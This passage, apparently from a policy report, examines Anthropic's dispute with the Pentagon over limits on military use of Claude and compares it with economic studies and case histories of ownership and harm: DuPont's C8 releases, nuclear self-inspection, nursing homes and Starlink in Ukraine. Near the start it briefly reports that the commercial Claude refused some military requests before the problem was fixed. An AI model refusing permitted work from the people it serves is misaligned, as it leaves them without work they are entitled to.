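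Anthropic has good answers on the facts. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or switch off a model already in use. It also had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in its usage policy, which were only contract terms.

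These answers deal with the fear of sabotage better than with the question of authority. Anthropic still trains each new model and so decides what that model will refuse. People who are glad Anthropic refused these two uses should also ask whether they would accept a refusal by an owner whose judgement they distrust, such as Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network that armies rely on in wartime.

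A company that refuses to sell something does not decide government policy as long as the government can buy it elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. But the move took time. Freedom Bunker reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In September the department still expected to need until October to move its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). So the Pentagon depended partly on one private company for about seven months.

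The democratic objection is therefore strong against a supplier that changes its terms once the customer depends on it, or interferes during an operation. It is weaker against Anthropic, because its two limits had been in the military usage policy from the start and the Pentagon asked for the new terms. An elected government also has more open ways to get what it wants. Congress could require suppliers to accept all lawful uses, and voters could judge the result.

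### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In July it published the limits in its contracts, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This list is longer than the one for which the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

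The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how these limits fit with the demand for all lawful uses. They may forbid only what the law already forbids. If the Pentagon lawfully bought location records on millions of Americans and wanted an AI system to compile a file on each person, Anthropic's limit would prevent this, but a limit that followed the law would not. Amodei told his staff that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

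The other possibility is that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic. That would support Lin's finding that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism. OpenAI describes its role more modestly, saying companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The terms for Google and xAI are not public either. Because Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, both companies probably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. If so, Google and xAI, unlike Anthropic, let the law set the limits, as the government's lawyers read it.

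### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract was worth up to $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $3 billion, the loss would be a little over 4% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

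The true cost so far probably lies between these figures. Lin's rulings blocked the broadest measures, and the surviving designation covers only work for the Pentagon. In April the appeals court described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has checked that figure. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the drug regulator.

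When Amodei refused, the possible loss was much larger. Google, for example, works for the Pentagon, supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and owns part of it, so under Hegseth's announcement it would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion two weeks earlier. If the company saw a 5% chance that the government would enforce a complete boycott, and expected a boycott to destroy half its value (both figures are invented), refusing had an expected cost of $9.5 billion, or 2.5% of its value. As a share of the company's value at each time, that is more than ten times the estimated cost of its six-week training delay.

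Amodei may have thought the risk was much lower, since Hegseth's threat went beyond what the law allowed and a judge blocked it within a month. Even so, the refusal is probably the biggest known risk a frontier developer has taken to limit the use of a system. It is also the clearest case of a developer holding firm under outside pressure to give in.

The dispute also brought Anthropic some benefits. Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude. If the publicity permanently raised Anthropic's other revenue by 1%, the company would bring in nearly $700 million more a year, about seven times what the contract could have paid. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the refusal helped its reputation among people it might want to hire. Its revenue and market value have grown enormously since February, but better models could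 explain most of that growth. The government cited the growth as proof that the designation had done no harm, but Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

Anthropic also had Mythos, which the government could not easily replace. In April, while officials were still defending the designation, the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A weaker company might not have won its customer back so soon, so refusing may harm leading developers less than others.

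### Conviction, structure or business

The companies' legal designs do not explain their different answers well. Anthropic has a public mission and a trust that elects directors. OpenAI is also mission-controlled, and its directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's do, yet it signed. In 2018, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that pledge in 2025, though its founders control the company much as they did in 2018. Company law would have let an ordinary company refuse as well.

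Anthropic's own conduct also supports this. Its new safety policy, which dropped the unconditional promise to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. That week, the same owners, under the same charter, gave up one costly commitment and defended another. They may have thought that pausing on their own would achieve little because rivals would carry on, whereas refusing these two uses would at least keep their own model out of them.

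The founders' convictions fit the evidence better. Amodei exchanged the emails with Michael, attended the meeting and issued the refusal himself. In January he had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. The structure may still have protected him, because investors raised concerns about the dispute but had too few votes to remove him. However, Zuckerberg and Musk have similar protection without a trust.

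A commercial motive is harder to rule out. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and abandoning two well-known limits under threat could have driven away customers and staff. Yet a company interested only in profit would probably have looked for vague wording that both sides could accept, especially with a boycott threatened. Anthropic wrote that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", but it could have written this out of conviction or to protect its brand.

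This single case does not show how much each motive mattered, because the founders, the mission and the brand all favoured refusal. Isolating the trust's contribution would require a case in which the chief executive wanted to sign. The dispute does show that a private owner may refuse a powerful customer even when the threatened cost is large.

The designation may also make other owners less willing to refuse the Pentagon. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI did publish its own limits four months after the designation, but it already had its contract by then, and a developer still negotiating one has more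 to lose.

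## Statistical studies of ownership and harm in other industries

Economists can study the effects of ownership more closely in older industries than in a single case like Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which can't be repeated under a different owner. In those industries, hundreds of plants, banks or nursing homes do much the same work, and only some of them change hands or come under a new liability rule, so economists can compare them with the rest. Six studies test the effects of four quantities from the economic models: how much of the harm the owner bears, how closely revenue depends on safety, how concentrated control is, and how far ahead the owner looks.

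The most convincing comparisons use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, for example, that accidents fall by 30% at plants that get a new owner and by 20% at plants that keep the old one. Something other than the sale presumably caused the 20% fall, so the economist attributes the remaining ten percentage points to the new owner. This estimate is wrong if the plants that changed hands would have improved faster even without a sale.

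### Parent companies that no longer pay for the cleanup

The American Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites that they own or operate. A cleanup costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a small subsidiary, and the government may then try to collect from the parent company. Before 1998, its chances of success depended on where the subsidiary's plant was. Appeals courts in some regions, including the one that covers California, could hold a parent liable because it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere, including Texas, held a parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that general control of a subsidiary was not enough to make a parent liable. The ruling gave parent companies with subsidiaries in California protection that those with subsidiaries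 in Texas mostly already had.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) compares the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003. Many of the 6,953 parent companies in the data had plants in both groups, which allowed comparisons between plants under the same management. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic waste put into the ground rose by 5–9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. If the ruling had made no difference, estimates this large would turn up less than 1% of the time. The version published in 2021 gives the same range.

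The plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes, but they did not produce more. Pollution did not rise at plants that had no parent company and whose owners therefore gained nothing from the ruling. This makes it less likely that a regional event caused the increase at the other plants.

The percentages are less reliable than they appear. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, and pollution is measured as the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds, so a rise from 0 to 10 pounds counts about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 11,000. The zeros do not explain the increase, however, because it also appears among plants that were already polluting the ground. The margin of error is calculated from only eleven court regions, which is few for the usual formulas, although the result holds when any one region is removed.

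This study tests the effect of the share of harm that the owner bears, and its results fit Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Akey and Appel found that the response came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, which were the most likely to cause harm they could not pay for. The response was also stronger where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price.

### Reactors sold to profit-seeking operators

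Electricity reform let economists check whether owners whose income depends on profit neglect safety. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the buyers had to sell at market prices and could keep their profits.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the sold reactors with the unsold ones before and after the sales, and found that safety improved. Fires, unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. The sold reactors were also running more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that generation rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales, and *Electricity Market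 Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney 2019) confirmed that output rose. A reactor that runs for more hours has more chances to go wrong, so even an unchanged number of incidents would have been a good result.

But incidents are rare, and Hausman (2014) calls the estimates noisy in a summary of her paper. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as faults in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect. Without 2008 and 2009, it was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Critics of the sales had feared that they would make the reactors more dangerous. The most cautious reading is that the sales did not visibly do so and may have made the reactors somewhat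 safer.

The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Most of the cost of nuclear power goes into building the plant, and running it is cheap. Suppose a reactor produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day and sells them at an invented price of 4 cents each. A month's shutdown then loses about $29 million of sales, most of which would have been profit. If the operator skips $2 million of maintenance and this raises the chance of such a shutdown by ten percentage points, it saves $2 million but loses $2.9 million on average. The old utilities had less reason to make this calculation, because regulators let them recover their costs from customers.

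Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close a plant it considers unsafe. Without one, an owner could keep running a damaged reactor and earning money from it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some indirect support, finding that American reactors that went through longer reviews before getting an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, and the plants with longer reviews may have differed in other ways. Operators also monitor each other through an industry body, which gives them another reason to keep standards up.

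The safety data come partly from the people being inspected. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, a study of French reactors, points out that managers must declare incidents but may have personal reasons not to, for instance if their salary depends on the incident record. Emergency shutdowns are hard to hide, but they also cost a profit-seeking owner money, so they may become less frequent even while slower and less visible faults get worse.

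The data cannot show whether the risk of a meltdown changed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of fifty reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year. The chance of at least one meltdown in ten years would be about 5%, or about 10% if careless new owners doubled the risk. Either way, the most likely outcome is ten years without a meltdown, in which case an economist comparing the two records would see no difference. Hausman assumes that small incidents and disasters rise and fall together. This is plausible for reactors, because engineers know many of the ways a small fault, such as a failed pump, can lead to a damaged core.

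The owner's share of the harm also shrinks as accidents get larger. Dubin and Rothwell observe in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island showed an accident can cost the utility more than it costs the public, whereas the damage outside the plant at Chernobyl was enormous. An owner's interest in its own reactor may be enough to make it careful about accidents like Three Mile Island, but it clearly isn't enough for accidents like Chernobyl. Hausman gives limited liability as a reason private incentives alone are inadequate. She adds that the result may not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

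### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Nursing homes are a useful contrast because they can keep earning after their care gets worse. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, try to raise their value, and usually sell them within several years. These firms owned less than 1% of American skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

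*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examined whether patients were more likely to die in nursing homes bought by private equity firms. The study used records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The data ran from 2000 to 2017, and the researchers counted deaths during a stay and in the 90 days after it (Tradeoffs, *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality*, 2021). Most American nursing homes are run for profit, so the study largely compared private equity firms with other profit-seeking owners. This isolates the effect of private equity better than a comparison with charities would.

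The homes admitted healthier patients after private equity firms bought them, so simply comparing death rates would have made the new owners look better than they were. To avoid this bias, the study used the distance between patients and homes. People tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill they are. It found that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. At a hypothetical death rate of 100 per 1,000 patients, that would mean 11 more deaths. Staffing, compliance with care standards and patients' wellbeing also declined, which helps to explain the additional deaths.

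The 2021 version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated the rise in mortality at 10%, or 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. The revised abstract drops that total, and Gupta and colleagues now describe the effects as "nuanced", with harm to a subset of patients. The 11% applies only to people whose choice of home depended on distance, so using it to estimate deaths among all patients would be risky. The direction and rough size of the effect stayed the same through three years of revision.

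One of the researchers, Constantine Yannelis, had expected better outcomes because private equity firms are often good at running businesses. His explanation, in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*, is that a home has little financial incentive to improve care or even to keep its patients alive, especially if its owner wants quick results. Profit margins in the business are only 1–2% a year, so the obvious way to earn more is to spend less on staff. Families find it hard to judge care in advance, and the government pays much of the bill.

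A stronger profit motive was associated with fewer or unchanged incidents at reactors and with more deaths in nursing homes. The buyers in both industries may have been equally motivated by profit, but a badly run reactor shuts down and loses money immediately, while a badly run nursing home can replace a resident who dies with a new one.

### Listed companies, large owners and dispersed shareholders

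People who distrust stock markets expect unlisted companies to behave better because their owners are few, involved and free of the pressure of quarterly results. Shive and Forster (2019) tested this on greenhouse gas emissions in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, a draft of a paper published in 2020. They matched American companies' accounts to the environmental regulator's records for 2007–2016 and compared companies of similar size and debt in the same industry, state and year. Independent unlisted companies emitted 33% less than listed ones, and 72% less among the heaviest emitters. They also paid fewer and smaller fines in some versions of the test.

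These large gaps call for some caution. Before any adjustment, the unlisted companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than the listed ones, so the result depends on adjusting correctly. Among electric utilities, where the amount of power generated is known, the gap shrank to about a fifth, and it halved again once the comparison accounted for the age of the generators. Unlisted companies were only about a tenth of those with emissions data. Just 21 companies switched between listed and unlisted, so it is hard to tell whether listing makes a company dirtier or dirtier companies tend to list. The unlisted group also includes power cooperatives owned by their customers, who are a poor comparison for a technology founder.

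Unlisted companies owned by private equity firms, however, polluted about as much as listed ones, so concentrated control alone does not explain the difference. Shive and Forster also looked for signs that personal responsibility matters and found mixed evidence. Listed companies emitted no less when one person was both chief executive and chair of the board. They emitted about 7% less for each extra director, even though a bigger board should dilute responsibility. Companies in which mutual funds held more of the stock also emitted less, either because the funds pressed them to or because the funds chose cleaner companies.

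The paper also mentions earlier findings that restaurants' health records and workplace safety improved after private equity takeovers. These fit the contrast between reactors and nursing homes. A restaurant that fails its health inspection can lose customers, and injured workers are expensive, so an owner who cuts costs carefully has reason to prevent both. A power station, by contrast, doesn't lose customers because of its carbon dioxide emissions.

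Theory does not clearly show that concentrated owners do less harm either. Hart and Zingales predict that scattered shareholders feel too little responsibility to vote for costly good behaviour. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts nearly the opposite from self-interest alone. Large and small shareholders breathe the same air, but small ones give up less profit to clean it. If a delay costs a trillion-dollar company $5 billion, someone with 10% of the stock loses $500 million and someone with $1,000 of stock loses $5, though both are equally safe afterwards. Small shareholders should therefore want more caution if they understand the danger, but at most frontier developers they would not have enough votes to require it.

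Banks are a closer parallel to a company whose failures harm outsiders. Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, compared roughly 250 banks in more than 40 countries and found that banks were riskier where shareholders had more power relative to managers. They measured risk mainly by how far a bank's profits would have to fall to make it insolvent, relative to how much those profits usually varied. For example, a bank with capital equal to 8% of its assets and average profits of 1% of assets would be wiped out if its profits fell 9 points below average in a year. That fall is six times the usual variation if yearly profits typically vary by 1.5 points, but only three times if they vary by 3 points.

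The reasoning is that owners face the gamble Jensen and Meckling described, in which depositors and taxpayers share the worst losses. Managers could lose their jobs and have less to gain, so they prefer less risk. *Corporate Governance, Regulation, and Bank Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2006), an earlier draft, more specifically attributes the push for risk to large owners with substantial cash-flow rights. The finding fits Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek or Elon Musk at SpaceX better than Anthropic's founders, whose share of the votes is far larger than their share of the profits.

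This study compares different banks rather than the same bank under successive owners, so it may be that bold investors seek large stakes in banks that are already risky. The pattern also seems to weaken when the sample includes small banks. But it reappears in the years up to the 2008 crisis, when banks with shareholder-friendly governance were closer to insolvency, especially large banks in countries that could afford to rescue them.

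Ownership also changed how well regulation worked. The 2006 draft reported that capital requirements and official supervision did not affect risk, but by 2009 Laeven and Levine had concluded that the effect depends on who owns the bank. VoxEU's *Bank governance and regulation* explains that a rule barring banks from some profitable activities makes a bank less valuable to own, so a powerful owner may take more risk in the activities still allowed, while a manager with a salary to protect may not. A safety rule for AI developers could likewise increase risk-taking if it made the company less valuable to own without limiting the dangerous activity itself.

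### Companies that foundations own

OpenAI's control by a nonprofit looks unusual in America but would be familiar in Denmark. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define enterprise foundations as self-governing bodies that own companies and have no owners themselves. Carlsbergfondet's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) lists the brewer Carlsberg, the German engineering company Bosch and India's Tata group among its examples.

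*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundations with other owners. It found that foundations keep their companies longer, replace managers less often and borrow less. Their companies also score higher on an index of long-term behaviour. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that a mission-controlled company plans for the long term.

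The study of foundation-owned companies is much weaker evidence about restraint. It did not measure pollution, accidents or any other harm to outsiders, and a company can plan decades ahead while damaging its neighbours. Companies may keep managers longer because they are patient, or because nobody can replace the board. Foundations also choose or inherit particular kinds of business, and only successful founders have a company worth leaving to a foundation. After publication, Thomsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine such foundations, including the one that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, had helped to pay for the research. The grants guaranteed the researchers' independence, but the original paper should have disclosed them.

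The finding about debt may be the most useful one for AI, because a company that owes little can more easily hold its systems back. Anthropic's computing contracts make that harder, even if the people who control the company are patient.

### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

Frontier AI differs from these industries mostly in ways that should make its owners less careful. The table lists the differences that affect owners' incentives.

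| Industry | What happens to income after harm | Who can see the harm | What caution costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Stops while the plant is shut | The operator and a regulator on site | Maintenance |
| Nursing homes | Mostly continues | Medicare, from its own records | More staff |
| Toxic waste | Continues until a cleanup bill arrives, perhaps after the plant has closed | The plant, which must report it | Better equipment |
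| Frontier AI | Depends on customers, courts and governments | Often only the developer | Delayed sales and perhaps a lost lead |

The difference is clearest for nuclear reactors, where carelessness leads to shutdowns and maintenance helps to avoid them. For an AI developer, a pause is often the precaution itself, and it loses revenue whether or not the model would have done any damage. A reactor that has been off for a month can also sell its power at the market price the day it restarts, and no rival will have used that month to build something that makes it obsolete. Hausman's explanation concerns plants that are already built, whose owners want them running reliably, so it applies better to the upkeep of a model on sale than to the decision to train or release a new one.

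An incentive like the one in nuclear power could still arise in AI. The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 because officials thought a safeguard was too weak, and the order cost Anthropic sales. If developers expected such orders whenever their safeguards failed, spending on safeguards would protect revenue, much as maintenance does at a reactor. But the department has no staff inside the companies to check models the way nuclear inspectors check plants, and owners who doubt that anyone will notice a fault have less reason to fix it.

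Both owners and economists have trouble measuring the harm from AI development. Toxic waste can be measured in pounds and Medicare records deaths, but no agency counts near misses in AI training. Chen and Wittry (2026) note in *Production and Externalities* that companies have wide discretion over practices that outsiders find hard to observe and regulate. Their example is drug companies whose aggressive opioid marketing did far more damage than the companies could be made to pay for. Many decisions inside an AI developer, such as how long to test a model or whether to let it help train the next one, are at least as hard for outsiders to see.

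The harms in these six studies were also limited in size. Even the largest estimate, 20,150 deaths over twelve years, was spread across many nursing homes, so owners and regulators could in principle learn from one failure before the next. An AI disaster that did more damage than the developer was worth might happen only once, so neither the company's earlier record nor a study of past incidents would show whether its owners had been careful or lucky.

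Akey and Appel's result probably carries over best to frontier AI because it depends least on the industry. It requires only that owners can leave others to cover part of the cost of a harm, and every frontier developer's shareholders can do that if the harm is large enough. The size of the effect does not carry over. The 5–9% rise in ground pollution came from a modest change in one liability rule, among companies that other environmental laws still covered. Nobody has observed what a trillion-dollar company does when the possible harm and the reward for hurrying are both many times larger.

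## Case histories: private control of other powerful assets

Statistical studies show how owners behave on average, but they rarely show what owners knew when they took a risk or who tried to stop them. Histories of single companies and industries can reveal both when internal documents or insiders' accounts become public.

### DuPont and C8

From 1951 to 2013 the chemical company DuPont used PFOA, also known as C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's choices from thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits.

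By the early 1980s DuPont knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. It had monitored the babies of seven women who worked with C8, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the C8 unit but did not tell the authorities or people living near the plant. In 1984 employees quietly sampled tap water in the area and found C8 in it.

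That May, senior managers met to decide whether to stop using C8, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The managers chose to carry on, and DuPont then more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, converting later sums into their value in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using C8 | About $1.1 billion |
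| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours (a deliberately low estimate) | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

Each dollar spent on the incinerator could have prevented nearly $20 of harm to society, but buying it was worthwhile for DuPont's shareholders only if the chance of being caught and made to pay was above 19% ($18.8 million divided by $100 million).

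The last figure in the table is small because the payments came late. DuPont paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it between 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8%, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984, the largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth about $31 million at the time of the meeting. If DuPont had expected to pay the same total within five years, the incinerator would have been worth buying at a 3% chance of being caught.

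Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's managers put the chance of exposure as high as 19%. When the environmental regulator offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports of risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont was also very unlucky to be exposed. A farming family whose cattle had died found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he noticed a single reference to an obscure chemical in tens of thousands of documents.

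No document shows the managers making this calculation. The memo of the 1984 meeting records a "consensus" that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although it left out key findings. The managers may have convinced themselves that C8 was safe enough, but they were not simply ignorant, since insiders called it the company's "number one legal issue". DuPont chose not to study the danger further and had little financial reason to, because new evidence could have helped future plaintiffs.

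DuPont had enough money to pay for the harm, so the judgment-proof problem does not explain its decision. The company had existed since 1802 and had a reputation for planning far ahead, but the people who made the decision did not bear the consequences. By the time newspapers covered C8, they had died or retired, or the coverage did not name them.

An AI developer's owners have most reason to prevent harms that are sudden and easy to trace, such as an attack on a hospital by their own model. They have much less reason to prevent harm that builds up slowly and shows only in the company's own data, such as a chatbot making a small share of its users more depressed. They may not act even when a safeguard is cheap. DuPont didn't install the incinerator, though it would have cost less than 2% of the profits at stake. Larger fines may not help much, because they also give a company more reason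 to hide what it knows. Making the company pay sooner, or protecting employees who speak up, would probably do more.

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), two weeks later according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. No law required the industry to do this. By the following January, INPO had a base in Atlanta and an annual budget of $11 million, as Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* reported at the time. Plant operators fund INPO, which sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect every American nuclear plant.

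Each plant gets a numerical grade, which INPO keeps from the public but discusses with the operator's chief executive. One executive, quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." James Ellis, who used to run INPO, says it also holds operators to account through pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates. Chief executives have to explain poor results to their peers.

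Nuclear operators cared about safety at each other's plants because a second bad accident could have turned the public and the regulator against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits the industry's self-regulation with transforming its safety.

The Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and considers it the reason INPO exists. That seems too strong, because in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, roughly what the reactor in the earlier example earned in five days, and a general shutdown would have cost far more. Today the contribution can exceed $150 million per reactor, which is a serious threat in itself. Devanney adds that an operator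 outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO still needed a regulator that could close plants. INPO had warned Philadelphia Electric for years about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company's chairman and president left.

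Critics thought the arrangement made the regulator too passive. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes a commission official who complained that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The public cannot easily judge this criticism because the grades are secret, although the secrecy probably also makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes.

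The economists Wolak and Taylor think INPO's monitoring and incentives helped the nuclear industry manage risk better than the financial industry did. But every American operator joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare with its members' plants. Other pressures may also have helped. The regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the reactor study found that operators selling at market prices lose money whenever a reactor stops.

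AI developers could copy the shared liability. Suppose that five of them each had to pay up to $20 billion if any one caused a disaster, and that a careless developer added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster (both figures are invented). This would cost each of the other four an expected sum of up to $200 million a year, so they would gladly pay for good inspectors. The inspections would be harder to copy, because an inspector from a rival AI developer would see trade secrets worth billions. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching another utility how to run a reactor safely.

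### Responsible Care, a pledge without inspectors

Seven months after DuPont's meeting about C8, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies then had much the same reason to police one another as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island. In the late 1980s their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness with their neighbours. In the programme's first decade, the association did not send outside inspectors to check compliance or expel companies for breaking the codes.

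Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

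The likely explanation is that membership let a company benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. DuPont was a member and kept releasing C8. The study cannot prove that the lack of sanctions caused the failure, because companies chose whether to join and those that did may have had harder problems to fix. Even so, it is a reason not to read much into an AI developer's signature on a joint safety pledge that nobody enforces.

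### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. SpaceX decided where the service would work, and two incidents that September raised the question of whether Elon Musk should have that power.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk reported that Musk had wrecked a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet by ordering engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He had refused an emergency request to extend it because he thought this would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk had therefore declined to expand a service rather than cut off a user during an operation.

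In July 2025, however, Reuters reported that Musk had cut off users elsewhere. Three people familiar with the order said he told a senior engineer to end coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake (Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025)). SpaceX staff switched off at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) adds that surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. The Kherson account is less certain than the Crimean one because it relies on anonymous sources, while Musk confirmed the refusal over Crimea.

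Musk apparently acted on his own authority. The Daily Asian Age (2025) reported that Reuters could not determine whether American officials had discussed the Kherson outage with him afterwards. Fortune (2023) reported that after the Crimean story broke, Senator Jack Reed, then chair of the armed services committee, said that no private citizen could "have the last word" on national security.

The American government responded by paying for the service. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine. Isaacson said Musk had sold the military full control over part of the service, so he could no longer decide where that part worked. The full terms are not public. The contract also gave Washington more power over Ukraine. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not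 sign a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report.

For AI developers, the case shows how quickly a founder with undivided control can hold a system back, even from an army at war. It is weaker evidence that a founder would give up money to do so, because Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to, and SpaceX was asking the Pentagon that autumn to take over the cost of Ukraine's service. It is also unclear whether restraint was the safer choice. Musk feared that Ukrainian advances could lead to nuclear war, but he could act on that fear without convincing anyone else, and soldiers would bear the consequences if he was wrong.

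If a supplier cut off Kherson as reported, it did what the Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would do. A government that has seen one supplier do this has more reason to demand full control from the next, even if that supplier's limits were clear from the start.

### Makers of synthetic DNA

A biologist can order DNA online by sending a company the genetic sequence she wants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recounts how a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a commercial supplier that had not checked the order properly. Responsible suppliers now compare each order with databases of dangerous germs and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer before deciding whether to make the DNA.

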